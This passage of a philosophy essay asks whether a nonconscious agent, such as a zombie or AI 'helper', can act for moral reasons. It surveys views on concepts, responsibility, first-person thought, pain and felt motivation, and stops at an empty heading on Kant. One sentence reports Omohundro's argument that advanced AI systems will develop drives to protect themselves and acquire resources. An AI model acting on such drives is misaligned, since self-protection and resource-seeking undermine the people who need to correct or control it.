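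The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno is a neo-sentimentalist. Roughly, he explains moral concepts such as wrongness by the emotions that are appropriate to an act, such as guilt or anger. He argues that anyone who uses "morally wrong" correctly must have mastered attributing these emotions, and so must know when they are appropriate. He was writing in 2016 about the robots of that time and didn't rule out that later ones might become full moral agents.

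In Rodogno's comparison with colour, which Semler reports, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light reflected by anything she touches. She can sort tomatoes from limes and draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she can't really grasp why some colours go with calm or tiredness, because these connections depend on what the colours look like. He thinks that a being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

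Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why. She might work out for herself that people associate red with anger because blood and fire are red. If she misses a few connections, it seems excessive to say she lacks the concept of red altogether.

Semler also appeals to Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees something red, but Semler says they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red. She did have one concept of red, since she could write a textbook on it. But many of them think she gains a second when she leaves the room, a concept of what red looks like, which she could have only by seeing it. Rodogno could say that the concept of wrongness is like this second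 one.

Mary has also had many experiences, though none of red. Her case suggests that someone can understand a colour without having seen it, but it does not show that a being with no experiences could understand anything about experience.

The concept of pain is a harder test, because pain is an experience and is so important in morality. Semler distinguishes a first-person concept, which comes from feeling pain, from a third-person one, which we use when we think about other people's pain. A being that had never felt pain could know that people try to avoid it, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

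This seems right about obligations, at least in ordinary cases. A doctor can know that she should treat a patient's kidney stone pain without having had kidney stones. One could object that her third-person concept of that pain depends on her having felt some pain, so that she thinks of it as worse than a bad toothache. But the helper could instead identify pain as the state that injuries cause in people and that they are desperate to end.

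Wrongness is easier still, because it isn't an experience. Even if neo-sentimentalism is true, the helper needs to know when guilt or anger would be *appropriate*, and one can often judge this without feeling either. Rodogno could compare wrongness to being funny. Someone with no sense of humour may learn which jokes make people laugh, but he won't know whether a new kind of joke is funny. But we can usually say much more about why an act is wrong than about why a joke is funny. If the helper hears about a new kind of fraud, it can ask who is deceived and who loses money.

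Such reasoning needs more than a list of wrong acts. Semler suggests that having concepts may require being able to recombine them, so that someone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". Similarly, the helper should be able to consider whether helping might sometimes be wrong, as when it would be helping an art thief. This test is demanding, but feeling isn't one of its stated requirements.

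Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness. Children do seem to learn about wrongness partly through guilt and other people's anger. But Semler thinks a being could also learn the concept from examples or definitions, and how people acquire a concept doesn't settle what it is to have it.

### What if moral judgements are feelings?

So far, we have treated the judgement that helping is right as a belief. Non-cognitivists deny this, because they think moral judgements don't describe the world the way beliefs about the weather do. A. J. Ayer thought that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing disapproval of it. If judging an act to be right consists in *feeling* approval of it, then the dutiful helper has never judged anything to be right, though it could say the words "helping is right".

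This would give defenders what they need. The agent with the phone could still believe that its friend was calling and act on that belief, because a belief about a phone call isn't a feeling. Moral reasons would be the only reasons it couldn't act for.

But non-cognitivists needn't identify moral judgements with feelings. Mogensen cites Allan Gibbard, who holds that to judge something rational is to accept a norm that permits it. On Gibbard's account, accepting a norm roughly means being motivated to act on it and being disposed to avow it sincerely in discussion with others, neither of which requires feeling anything. If judging that helping is right were a state of this kind, the helper could make that judgement. It also wouldn't need a separate desire to do what is right, since the judgement would already motivate it.

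Gibbard's account of *moral* judgement, however, gives less support to the idea that the helper can make such judgements. He thinks that to call an act wrong is to say it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. Accepting norms for guilt presumably requires some tendency to feel guilty when they apply, which the helper can't have. It might still accept them for those who can feel guilt, just as a man can accept that pregnant women shouldn't smoke. It is less clear whether that is enough for a moral judgement about its *own* acts, because it would be judging itself by a norm it could never follow.

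Some philosophers hold the reverse, that emotions are themselves judgements of value. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum defend versions of this view, but they identify emotions with only certain value judgements, so the helper wouldn't have emotions simply because it makes judgements of value. For Nussbaum, the relevant judgements concern the importance to us of things we can't control. Mogensen adds that the way one makes them matters too, since one can make the same judgement calmly or in a rage.

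Even if moral judgements are feelings, this rules out only agents that act on such judgements. The protective helper, like Huck, doesn't act on a judgement that it is doing right. It pulls the stranger out of the road because she is in danger. To exclude it, a defender would have to argue that a being without feelings can't understand danger or can't want anyone to be safe. The first claim seems unlikely, because knowing that a car could kill someone doesn't require a moral emotion. The second would again imply that such a being can't want to talk to a friend, unless caring about a stranger's safety involves something that wanting to talk does not.

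## Must an agent be conscious of its reasons in order to act on them?

Suppose the dutiful helper has never had an experience but believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. Someone could still deny that it acts for a moral reason. Perhaps an agent acts for a reason only if it consciously recognises that reason, and otherwise its belief and desire merely cause its behaviour, as hidden motives sometimes cause ours.

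The case of a sleepwalker makes attractive the idea that an agent must be conscious of its reasons to act on them. One night in May 1987, a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' house, assaulted his father-in-law and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He got on well with both of them and had a history of disordered sleep, and a jury acquitted him. Parks must have used a lot of information about the road to drive that far, but he doesn't seem to have attacked anyone for a reason of his own.

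Most philosophers who discuss such cases want to know when people deserve praise or blame. Their arguments apply to the helper only if acting for a reason requires the same kind of consciousness as deserving praise or blame does.

### Levy on information that the whole mind can use

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that we are responsible for an action only if we are conscious of the facts that make it morally good or bad. We don't also have to believe that it is good or bad. A burglar who knows he is taking a widow's savings meets the condition even if he has never wondered whether burglary is wrong.

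Levy means a functional kind of consciousness. The information must be guiding what the person does, and she must be able to bring it to mind easily, without a leading question, but she doesn't have to be thinking about it. In an example from Robison, someone carrying out a difficult rescue thinks only about which dial to turn and which switches to flip, but she could easily say that she is rescuing people.

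King and Carruthers discuss Levy's example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While getting dressed, she picks the necklace her spouse gave her on their first anniversary. Her belief about the date guides her choice, but she can't easily bring it to mind. She has probably looked at the calendar and walked past the wedding photographs all week without remembering. Levy doubts that her choice of necklace shows she is responsible for forgetting.

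Levy's argument relies on global workspace theory. As Shepherd and Levy (2020) restate it in *Consciousness and Morality*, an agent can assess an action against its own values, plans and projects only if the relevant information is in the global workspace. An agent that can't make this assessment lacks the control that responsibility requires, and its action doesn't express what it cares about.

*Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, suggests in reply that many unconscious attitudes would enter the workspace if the agent cared enough. A man may never have examined his unconscious sexism because it is compatible with his other attitudes, in which case his sexist acts do express what he cares about.

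Even if Levy is right about responsibility, his argument doesn't show that people never act on information they aren't conscious of, since the woman with the necklace does.

### Hatcher's argument from what persons are

Levy's argument also depends on disputed science. Chandra Sripada thinks that human beings can respond flexibly to reasons without bringing all their attitudes together, and Liad Mudrik and colleagues argue that unconscious processes can integrate information too. Hatcher defends a consciousness requirement that doesn't depend on who wins these disputes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

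1. People can be to blame only for responding to a reason that they represent at the time.
2. Only persons can be to blame for anything.
3. Chimps also respond to reasons that they represent, but they aren't persons. So blame requires a way of responding to reasons that only persons have.
4. What is special about this way must be how persons represent their reasons.
5. Persons are persons because they can reason.
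6. So people can be to blame only for responding to a reason that is available to their reasoning.

He uses "reasoning" to mean the slow, effortful kind we use when we hold back an insult, not the quick kind that lets us recognise a face.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it conflicts with Arpaly's view that moral concepts are what set persons apart. Hatcher answers that her view works only if these concepts are too hard for any animal but easy enough for nearly every human being, and he sees no independent reason to expect that. But most children can tell moral rules from conventions, so it wouldn't be very surprising if moral concepts fell within that range of difficulty.

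Even if the argument succeeds, it only concerns blame, and one of Hatcher's own examples suggests that acting for a reason is different. Zac takes a bag that he believes belongs to a poor woman. An unconscious desire to impress his dead father moves him to do it, and his belief about the woman only makes him hesitate. Hatcher thinks Zac could well be to blame, because he is conscious of a reason not to take the bag and takes it anyway. But he isn't conscious of the reason he acts *for*. Hatcher's requirement for blame therefore allows people to act for unconscious reasons.

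### Anscombe on knowing what you are doing

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is more directly relevant because it is about intentional action, not blame. For Anscombe, intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and an answer can give the agent's reason. If you ask someone why she is ringing a bell and she says "I didn't know I was ringing it", she wasn't ringing it intentionally. People who act intentionally know without observation what they are doing. Someone writing a letter doesn't have to watch her hand to know she is writing.

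Davidson objected that an agent can do something intentionally without knowing that it is doing so. A man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies may doubt that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he has made all ten intentionally. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he at least knows that he is pressing on the pad and why. This weaker requirement is quite plausible.

Anscombe's test doesn't require the agent to feel anything, though. She compares our knowledge of what we are doing with our knowledge of where our limbs are, and she denies that we work out their position from separate sensations. A nonconscious agent would fail her test if it had to watch a video of its own arm to discover what it was doing. But the dutiful helper needn't observe itself in this way. If someone asks why it is stepping into the road, it can answer "to pull her out" because that is its plan.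 Mogensen's worry about justification without experience is most pressing for perception, and Anscombe holds that we don't learn what we are doing by perceiving it.

### Acting on reasons we haven't noticed

Arpaly and George Sher are the best-known opponents of a consciousness requirement. Arpaly thinks that an awareness of Jim's humanity moves Huckleberry Finn, although he can't bring that awareness to consciousness. Sher holds that people can be responsible for an act if they have unconsciously but accurately processed the information available to them.

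Robison points out that these descriptions still involve some kind of awareness. Arpaly writes of what Huck perceives, and Sher requires "enough cognitive contact" with the evidence that the act is right. Arpaly also describes a jazz musician who improvises too fast to deliberate and a witty talker who doesn't deliberate before each joke. These examples show that we can act well without deliberating, but both people may still have access to the information they respond to. Robison therefore thinks the two sides disagree less than they suppose.

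Hatcher even counts Huck as conscious of his reason. Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He can't say what inclines him to protect Jim, but it plays a large part in a slow and difficult decision, so it must be available to his reasoning. In the same way, we can reason about a shade of blue we have no name for.

King and Carruthers present a stronger challenge, based on research on attention. If someone across the room says your name at a party, you often notice, even if you were listening to another conversation. They argue that a brain network compares unattended sights, sounds and memories with your goals and values, and redirects your attention if something seems important enough. They call this an unconscious decision about what to attend to.

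King and Carruthers apply this to the forgotten anniversary. Perhaps the calendar activated the woman's belief about the date, but her mind treated it as less important than her plans with friends, so it never became conscious. If so, her values had already affected how she used the information, and her spouse might reasonably complain that she didn't care enough. They admit that this wouldn't settle how much she is to blame, since she might have been busy with something serious. They also accept that conscious reflection usually brings more of a person's values to bear. An interviewer who rejects a black candidate because he "doesn't feel right" might have decided differently if he had thought about fairness.

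If this account of attention is right, a consideration can influence us through our values before we are conscious of it in any sense. It is less clear that we then act *for* that consideration, since redirecting attention is a very minimal action. But the account makes it harder to insist that values have no influence until consciousness begins.

### Robison on sensory cues

Many writers on both sides assume that an agent deserves credit only if it is aware of the facts that make its act right. Robison argues that nobody could meet this condition, because there are too many such facts. Helping Jim is right because he is a friend, because he isn't about to harm lots of people, because others would take away his freedom, because he never freely agreed to that, and so on. Similarly, someone looking after a sick child would need to know more than that the child is vulnerable and that she can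 help, because it would be wrong to stay if two others were drowning in the pond outside.

Requiring awareness of only some of these facts doesn't help. If Huck helped Jim simply because Jim was his friend, he might also help a friend steal. Thinking about the situation in moral terms isn't enough either. Robison imagines Soprano, who has promised to kill Tenor. Soprano is aware that killing is wrong and that people ought to keep their promises, and he spares Tenor partly because Tenor has been loyal. If Tenor had been disloyal, Soprano would have killed him without hesitation, so his doing the right thing was too accidental to earn him credit.

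What Soprano lacks, on Robison's view, is a *value-secured reliable tie to the right*. An agent has such a tie when:

- it is disposed to act rightly in situations of this kind
- this is because its values shape what it notices and how it responds

An act has moral worth to the extent that the agent's connection to what is right explains it. A prudent shopkeeper may reliably give correct change, but the value he places on profit explains this better than any connection to what is right.

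Robison's main example is Roscoe, an excellent listener who doesn't want anyone to feel needlessly uncomfortable. Because of this, he notices furrowed brows and changes in people's voices, and he pauses at the right moment. He may not be conscious that Nina wants to add something to her last point, or even that he has paused, and he might be surprised if someone praised his timing. Robison still thinks the pause has moral worth, because Roscoe's values explain why he reliably does this sort of thing.

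Consciousness plays a smaller role in this theory, but Robison considers it indispensable. Roscoe has to attend to the furrowed brow, at least for a moment, so that the information becomes widely available in his mind. Otherwise, Robison says, Roscoe's values could not shape his response. This is access consciousness, and the theory requires it only for sensory cues.

King and Carruthers's account of attention casts some doubt on this. If the mind compares information with the agent's values before making it widely available, values may have an effect before access. Robison himself says that values help determine what we notice. He could reply that a full response, such as pausing for Nina, requires access even if noticing doesn't. That may be true of human beings, but it seems more like a fact about how our minds work than a requirement on any possible agent.

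If Roscoe isn't aware that Nina wants to speak, he may not be acting for that reason. His act might still have moral worth even if his reason is vaguer, such as that somebody looks uncomfortable. We don't need to decide this in the stranger case, because the dutiful helper believes that helping is right and can say so.

### Would a zombie meet these conditions?

| Philosopher | What requires awareness | Kind of awareness | What the agent must be aware of |
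|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Responsibility | It guides behaviour and is easy to bring to mind | The facts that make the act good or bad |
| Hatcher | Blame | It is available to reasoning | A reason the agent acts on, or acts in spite of |
| Anscombe | Intentional action | Knowledge without observation | What the agent is doing, and why |
| Arpaly | Praise | Perceiving, without having to deliberate | The features that make the act right |
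| Sher | Responsibility | Access, without having to be conscious | Evidence that the act is right |
| Robison | Moral worth | Brief attention that makes information widely available | Sensory cues may be enough |

None of these philosophers requires the agent to be conscious that its act is *right*, and none of their conditions mentions experience. King and Carruthers say that the "feely" side of consciousness is arguably irrelevant, because what excuses people is not knowing what they were doing.

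A zombie has the same access to information as its human twin. If the human could easily say that she is rescuing people, so could the zombie. It can also reason slowly about whether to keep a promise, and a furrowed brow can catch its attention. On Hatcher's definition it counts as a person, as long as slow reasoning doesn't have to feel like anything. Levy already accepts that a zombie could be morally responsible.

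A defender of the consciousness requirement could say that experience is what gives an agent access to its reasons. Shepherd and Levy discuss this possibility, drawing on Susanna Siegel's view that perceptual experience presents things as being a certain way. When you see a cloud in a blue sky, you find it hard not to believe that the cloud is there. Some philosophers think we can perceive moral properties as well. Preston Werner compares two people who see youths pouring petrol on a cat, one of whom has an empathic dysfunction. He thinks that only the other person's experience represents what is happening as bad.

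One objection is that right and wrong acts can look exactly alike. A shooting you see in an alley may be murder or self-defence. Elijah Chudnoff therefore gives conscious intuition a role alongside perception. On his account, you see that someone needs help and intuit that there is a duty to help people in need.

Shepherd and Levy take seriously the worry that the experience explains nothing here, because what a state represents, or how reliably it responds to the world, may explain everything. This worry seems well founded in the case of the stranger. The dutiful helper might learn from its cameras that a car is coming, and from what others have told it that people in danger need help. If the experience matters because of the information it provides, another source could provide the same information.

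### Does the agent have to think of itself as "I"?

An agent with access to all its reasons may still need to know that it is the one acting. John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he checked his own sack only when he realised "*I* am making a mess." Philosophers call thoughts like this first-person or *de se* thoughts.

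Sebastián (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, thinks first-person thoughts are the main reason to doubt that AI systems could be responsible agents. He sees no barrier in principle to their meeting the usual requirements of control and knowledge. But a responsible agent must be aware of what it is doing and that it is the one doing it, and people usually assume that this requires some form of consciousness. He concludes that we can't settle the matter without a correct theory of first-person thought. Farina, in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, suggests that we may also need a theory of the self, if being aware of oneself as an agent presupposes awareness of a self.

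Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires first-person thoughts. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his belief "I am François", but they think a simpler explanation could be complete, in which François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks. On one model they offer, an agent has a stock of actions it can perform, and it acts whenever one of its intentions matches an action in the stock. François can make only François duck, so he doesn't need to pick himself out as "I".

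They don't claim that human beings work like this, only that some agent could. They also give versions of the story in which a helpful god moves François under the table whenever he has the right beliefs and desires, though they concede that one might say that he and the god act together. These versions are less convincing, because it's doubtful that François is in control if a god moves him. The model with the stock of actions avoids this problem. But if François had forgotten his name, he would find himself under the table without seeing what François's danger had to do with him.

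The protective helper acts on the thought that the stranger is in danger, which isn't a thought about the helper. The dutiful helper's motive is more likely to involve a first-person thought, because it wants to be the one who does what is right. If it only wanted right acts to happen, it could be just as satisfied when somebody else pulled the stranger out of the road.

It doesn't follow that the dutiful helper needs experience. Perry's thought was distinctive in its effect, which was to make him stop searching and look at his own sack. A zombie shopper would do the same when it realised that it was making the mess. To deny that the zombie could have this thought, one would have to show that thinking "I" requires being aware of oneself as a subject of experience, and a theory of first-person thought would have to settle whether it does.

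### What can sleepwalkers and absent-minded drivers show?

Benjamin Libet asked people to note when they felt the urge to move a hand, and found that the related brain activity began about 350 milliseconds earlier. In a later experiment, brain activity predicted which of two buttons people would press about seven seconds in advance, with around 60% accuracy. These findings can seem to show that consciousness does very little in human action. Shepherd and Levy argue that this brain activity can't reflect a final decision, because if people couldn't respond to anything that happened in the seven seconds before they acted, they couldn't drive a car.

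Schlosser, in *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, points out that findings like these concern access consciousness, because they are about what people can report, and that they concern only the control of an action just before and during it. He imagines a driver who causes an accident by overtaking without indicating. The driver may be fully responsible even though he wasn't consciously controlling whether he indicated, as long as he *could* have consciously controlled it. A zombie driver could also have this ability, since such control requires access consciousness but not experience.

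Like the passer-by who grabs the child, such a driver shows at most that we needn't be conscious of a reason each time we act on it. We may still need to have learned consciously beforehand, and Levy offers some evidence that we do. He argues that sleepwalkers can drive because they learned to drive while awake. People use smaller areas of the brain for a skill as they master it, and even when we pick up a pattern unconsciously, we seem to need to be conscious of the things that show the pattern. But this leaves open whether the learning depended on the experience or on the access that came with it.

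The failures of unconscious people don't count against the dutiful helper either. King and Carruthers note that during sleepwalking most of the cortex, including areas involved in making decisions, is inactive, as is much of the brain's evaluative network. They conclude that Parks wasn't responsible because his actions bypassed his values and his ability to decide, not simply because he was unconscious.

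We can test this by imagining a zombie twin of Parks, which has no experiences whether asleep or awake. When the twin sleepwalks, its values are cut off from its behaviour, just as his were. When it is awake, it can remember that it likes its mother-in-law and put the knife down. Its control differs between the two states just as the human Parks's does. Someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires consciousness can still say that the waking twin lacks something necessary, but sleepwalking provides no evidence of this.

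To find out whether experience itself is necessary, we would need to study someone who had full access to a consideration without experiencing it. Block's imagined blindsight patient comes close, but the patient would still have had a lifetime of other experiences.

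## Must an agent feel something in order to value others or be moved by moral reasons?

Block's imagined patient knows that there is an X in front of him, although he doesn't see it. Someone could accept that an agent might take in any fact this way and still doubt that it would *care* about the fact. If only agents that care can be moved by moral reasons, and only beings with feelings can care, then neither the dutiful helper nor the protective helper acts for a moral reason when it pulls a stranger out of the road.

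Véliz argues for a view like this, and one of her examples makes a good test. A woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz says that if the zombie has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it is responding to the reason the woman gave. Her general argument has two premises:

1. Beings that do not feel cannot value anything.
2. Beings that do not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
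3. So beings that do not feel cannot act for moral reasons.

The conclusion follows only if "value" means the same thing in both premises. If valuing the woman's comfort means having warm feelings about it, the first premise is obviously true, but the second is doubtful, because someone who steps off her foot out of duty, without warmth, still seems to act for a moral reason. If valuing her comfort means wanting her not to be hurt, for her own sake, and being willing to give things up to prevent it, the second premise is plausible, but the first needs an argument.

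Véliz says that the "values" of a machine that feels nothing would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. This may describe a simple program, but the zombie doesn't consult a list any more than its human twin does, so her first premise needs other support. She argues that an agent must know what pain is like to understand harm, that passions rather than beliefs move us to act, and that an agent responds to a reason only if it can feel drawn to act on it.

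### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz thinks that our feelings provide an "internal moral lab". Before we act, we imagine what might happen to other people. The thought of badly injuring someone may make us flinch, because we remember what physical pain feels like. A being that has never been in pain has no such memory, so on this view the zombie can't understand what it is doing to the woman.

Semler answers that the third-person concept of pain, the one we use for other people's pain, is enough. The zombie can have this concept and could even learn how bad different pains are by finding out what people would give up to avoid them. Semler borrows Alison Hills's account of understanding, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain this in her own words and draw the right conclusion about similar acts. The zombie can explain why it shouldn't stand on people's feet and work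 out that it shouldn't stand on a dog's tail either.

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Suppose one of them is standing on the woman's foot and steps off when she tells him it hurts. It would be strange to say her pain can't have been his reason. He has learned about pain from what other people say and do, just as the zombie has. Véliz could reply that the man has known fear and grief, so he has some idea of what it is to suffer.

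Véliz also worries that a machine would respond only to a stand-in for the moral reason. A programmer who didn't want a machine to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and it would refuse to vaccinate a child. The zombie doesn't have this fault, because it behaves as a considerate person would. It steps off the foot of someone too shy to complain, and it doesn't hurry if the woman's complaint is only a joke about an artificial foot. It is responding to the woman's pain, and it treats her words as evidence of that pain.

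### Is some acquaintance with pain enough?

Véliz thinks an agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. It needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler calls this minimum a "kernel" of experience and argues that it can't play the role Véliz gives it.

Her examples are about how far we can extrapolate from our own lives. If Mel has been sad now and then, that doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed person could reasonably object if Mel thought it did. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. We can also see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

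These examples count against the idea that we understand other people's suffering by magnifying our own. But a defender of that idea could claim less for the kernel. Perhaps Mel learns from her sadness only what it is for *anything* to feel bad, and can learn the rest of what depression is like from descriptions. The zombie would have only the descriptions. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious, so the examples can't rule this out.

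She asks such a defender to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and how having felt something unpleasant helps an agent understand morality more broadly. The second is especially hard, because it isn't obvious how having had a toothache would help anyone understand what is wrong with breaking a promise that nobody remembers.

Suppose we give the zombie a kernel by making it conscious for one minute, during which it has a toothache. Afterward it feels nothing again but keeps the information it gained. On Monday, before the toothache, it stepped off the woman's foot because it believed that it was hurting her and wanted her not to be hurt. On Wednesday, after the toothache, it does so again because of the same belief and desire. It may understand pain better on Wednesday, but it is hard to believe that it acted for no moral reason on Monday and that a minute of toothache has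 changed this.

A defender could say that a past toothache isn't enough, because the agent must still be able to feel. That may be a better view, but it replaces the claim that the zombie lacks knowledge with the claim that it lacks something it needs in order to care.

### Do Hume's passions have to be felt?

Véliz describes her view of moral agency as Humean. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that reason alone can't move anyone to act. If you are standing on a woman's foot, believing that you are hurting her won't make you move unless you also want her not to be hurt, or want something else that you would get by moving. Hume attributed such motivation to the passions. Véliz concludes that a being without feelings can't appreciate moral reasons and so has no moral motivation.

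But the zombie is supposed to act on a desire as well as a belief. It wants the woman not to be in pain, and on the functional theory of desire it can want this without feeling anything. Hume's argument about reason counts against the zombie only if passions have to be felt.

Hume gives Véliz less support than one might expect. He distinguishes violent passions from calm ones, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. He says we know the calm passions "more … by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation", and that people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. He also denies that calm passions have to be weak, and describes strength of mind as the tendency of a person's calm passions to prevail over the violent ones. So how strongly a passion moves us needn't match how strongly we feel it.

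Hume classes all passions as impressions, along with sensations, so he probably thought that even the calmest passion feels like something. But if the feeling can fade a great deal while the passion moves us as strongly as before, it isn't clear why the last trace of feeling should be what moves us. Véliz could say that without this trace there is no passion at all. She would then need an argument about what passions are, since Hume's argument shows only that belief can't move us on its own.

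Semler also objects that making feeling necessary for moral motivation conflicts with most philosophers' rejection of psychological egoism. The hedonistic form of egoism holds that everything we do aims at our own pleasure. These philosophers reject it because people sometimes help others for the others' sake, or because helping is right, regardless of how they themselves will feel.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we help people in order to feel good, but Véliz needn't think that. When you flinch at the thought of hurting someone, the flinch may help stop you even if you aren't trying to avoid the flinch itself. If you only wanted to avoid flinching, taking a pill that prevented it would serve you as well as not hurting the person. So one can reject egoism and still think a feeling must be one of the causes of a moral action.

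Semler also replies, more directly, that a nonconscious agent can want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it gets no enjoyment from having its own desires satisfied.

### Feeling the pull of a reason

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that advanced AI systems will develop "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Véliz thinks the word "drives" is misleading, because human drives involve felt pulls and these don't. In her view, an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason.

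The zombie on the woman's foot does change course because of what she tells it. Semler thinks Véliz mistakes what usually happens in human beings for what has to happen. People can follow their reasoning without feeling the force of their reasons, and they sometimes have to act against what they feel. A tired nurse may feel only the urge to sleep and still get up to check on a patient. Semler adds that if we learned that someone's moral decisions had never involved feelings but had changed whenever the reasons did, we wouldn't call her unresponsive to reasons.

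Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also argues from how we recognise moral agents. The argument is that we do this competently without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. One objection is that we do know that other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. Another is that consciousness could be a condition of moral agency even if it is hard to check for. People could recognise gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, although its atomic number is what makes it gold. This second objection seems to apply to the restricted argument too.

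Véliz also quotes David Shoemaker, who says that someone unable to feel would be unable to care, so all her options would be on an equal footing. That would seriously handicap any agent. But an option can stand out either by getting an agent's attention and taking priority over others, or by feeling urgent. The zombie breaks off its conversation and looks down when the woman cries out, so her cry stands out to it in the first way. If its options really were on an equal footing, it would dither, but it is as decisive as its human twin.

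### Coetsee on reasons that call out to us

Coetsee's *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* develops the idea of a felt pull more carefully, starting with Huckleberry Finn. If Huck deserves credit for helping Jim, he must somehow have appreciated a moral reason to help, although he believed that helping was wrong. Coetsee compares him to a young jazz pianist who has never studied theory. When she hears the band play a chord in a certain way, she feels it directing her to the next one. Similarly, Huck may feel that Jim's equal standing as a person calls on him to help. According to Coetsee, moral reasons are special because their authority doesn't feel as if it depends on our desires or tastes.

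The main argument concerns two cousins, Juliet and Silas, who see a man punch Benvolio in the eye. Both try to stop him. Benvolio's pain disturbs Juliet, but Silas just has a fetish about pain, which makes him want to stop it the way someone else might want to pop every purple balloon. In another version, other people's pain makes Silas feel itchy, and he tries to stop it to relieve the itch. In a third, he has all of Juliet's dispositions, but feels titillation where she feels moral admiration. Coetsee thinks that Silas never appreciates Benvolio's pain as a moral reason, and that he lacks the right feeling to do so.

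The example of the pianist suggests only that a feeling *can* let someone appreciate a reason. Coetsee makes the stronger claim that the feeling is necessary, although someone who has felt the call of a reason before may later appreciate a reason of the same kind without feeling it again. A being that has never felt anything has no earlier case to rely on, so Coetsee concludes that robots can't be full moral agents unless they are conscious. This requirement is weaker than Véliz's in one respect, because it allows for a stoic Kantian, like Spock in *Star Trek*, who has no emotions but still feels that reasons make demands on him.

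The case of the itchy Silas doesn't show that we need this requirement. Silas wants to be rid of an itch, and a cream would suit him just as well, so he differs from Juliet in what he wants as well as in what he feels. The zombie wants the woman's foot to stop hurting, and using a cream on itself wouldn't satisfy that desire.

The version of Silas who has all of Juliet's dispositions is a better test. His titillation is creepy, but that may be because it makes us suspect that he helps for the thrill. The zombie feels nothing when it steps off the woman's foot, so we have no such reason to suspect its motive.

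Another version of Silas is closer to the dutiful helper. A moral expert has taught him the correct theory, and he can always work out what morality requires. He believes that helping Benvolio is the moral thing to do, but he doesn't feel that Benvolio's pain has any bearing on what to do. Coetsee thinks Silas needs to feel called on to help. But Silas isn't described as wanting to do what is moral, so we can't tell whether he needs that feeling or just this desire. If we give him the dutiful helper's desire, his conclusion does bear on what he will do. Coetsee reports the complaint that such a desire is a fetish, but that complaint applies to conscious people too.

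### Smithies and Weiss on feelings and rational action

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, give feelings a different role. They think that feeling attracted to turning on a radio for its own sake gives you at least some reason to do it, where a reason is something that helps make an action rational given the information you have.

Quinn's radio man has no such feelings. Smithies and Weiss imagine him asking himself why he keeps turning on radios and concluding that he has no reason to. They hold that someone has a reason only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has it. A feeling of attraction passes this test because we can notice it and see that it favours the action, but a mere disposition to turn on radios does not.

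They don't think that motivation requires feelings. They describe an "affective zombie", which has no positive or negative feelings but has states that move it to act exactly as feelings move us. But they think feelings are required for *basic* desires, the ones we don't base on any further reason. They define a basic desire as either a feeling of attraction or aversion, or a disposition to have such feelings. Smithies later defines desire, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. On either theory, if the protective helper's concern for the stranger isn't based on a further reason, it isn't a desire, and the state that moves the helper is like the one that moves the radio man.

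The dutiful helper may be a better example. Smithies and Weiss consider someone who sees a person suffering and has no positive or negative feelings about it. They say the helper may still have a reason to help if he has reason to believe that relieving suffering is valuable, and that he presumably does. So on their account, feelings are sufficient but not necessary for having a reason to act. They also say that feelings explain all our desires, directly or indirectly, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that we desire some things because we believe they are valuable.

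But their example is a conscious person, and they deny that unconscious perception can by itself justify a belief. They would therefore say that a zombie has no good grounds for believing that anyone is suffering. As with Mogensen's similar worry, the reply is that an agent can act on a belief it has no good grounds for. Smithies and Weiss also say explicitly that they are discussing normative reasons, whereas the stranger case is about the reason that moves the helper.

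Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the feel of an attraction is what makes it relevant to rationality. Shaw discusses Ruth Chang's example of a donkey standing between two identical bales of hay that feels like having the one on the left. Chang thinks this feeling gives the donkey a reason to go left, because it would be puzzling if the donkey went right.

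Shaw agrees that it would be puzzling, but compares it to a failure to draw an obvious conclusion. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the match is off if it rains, but doesn't conclude that the match is off. We would suspect that her mind wasn't working normally, but we wouldn't have to say that her beliefs are themselves reasons. Shaw therefore proposes that we explain the role of attraction by its function. If this is right, it is hard to see why an unfelt state with the same function couldn't play the same role.

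### Kant on respect

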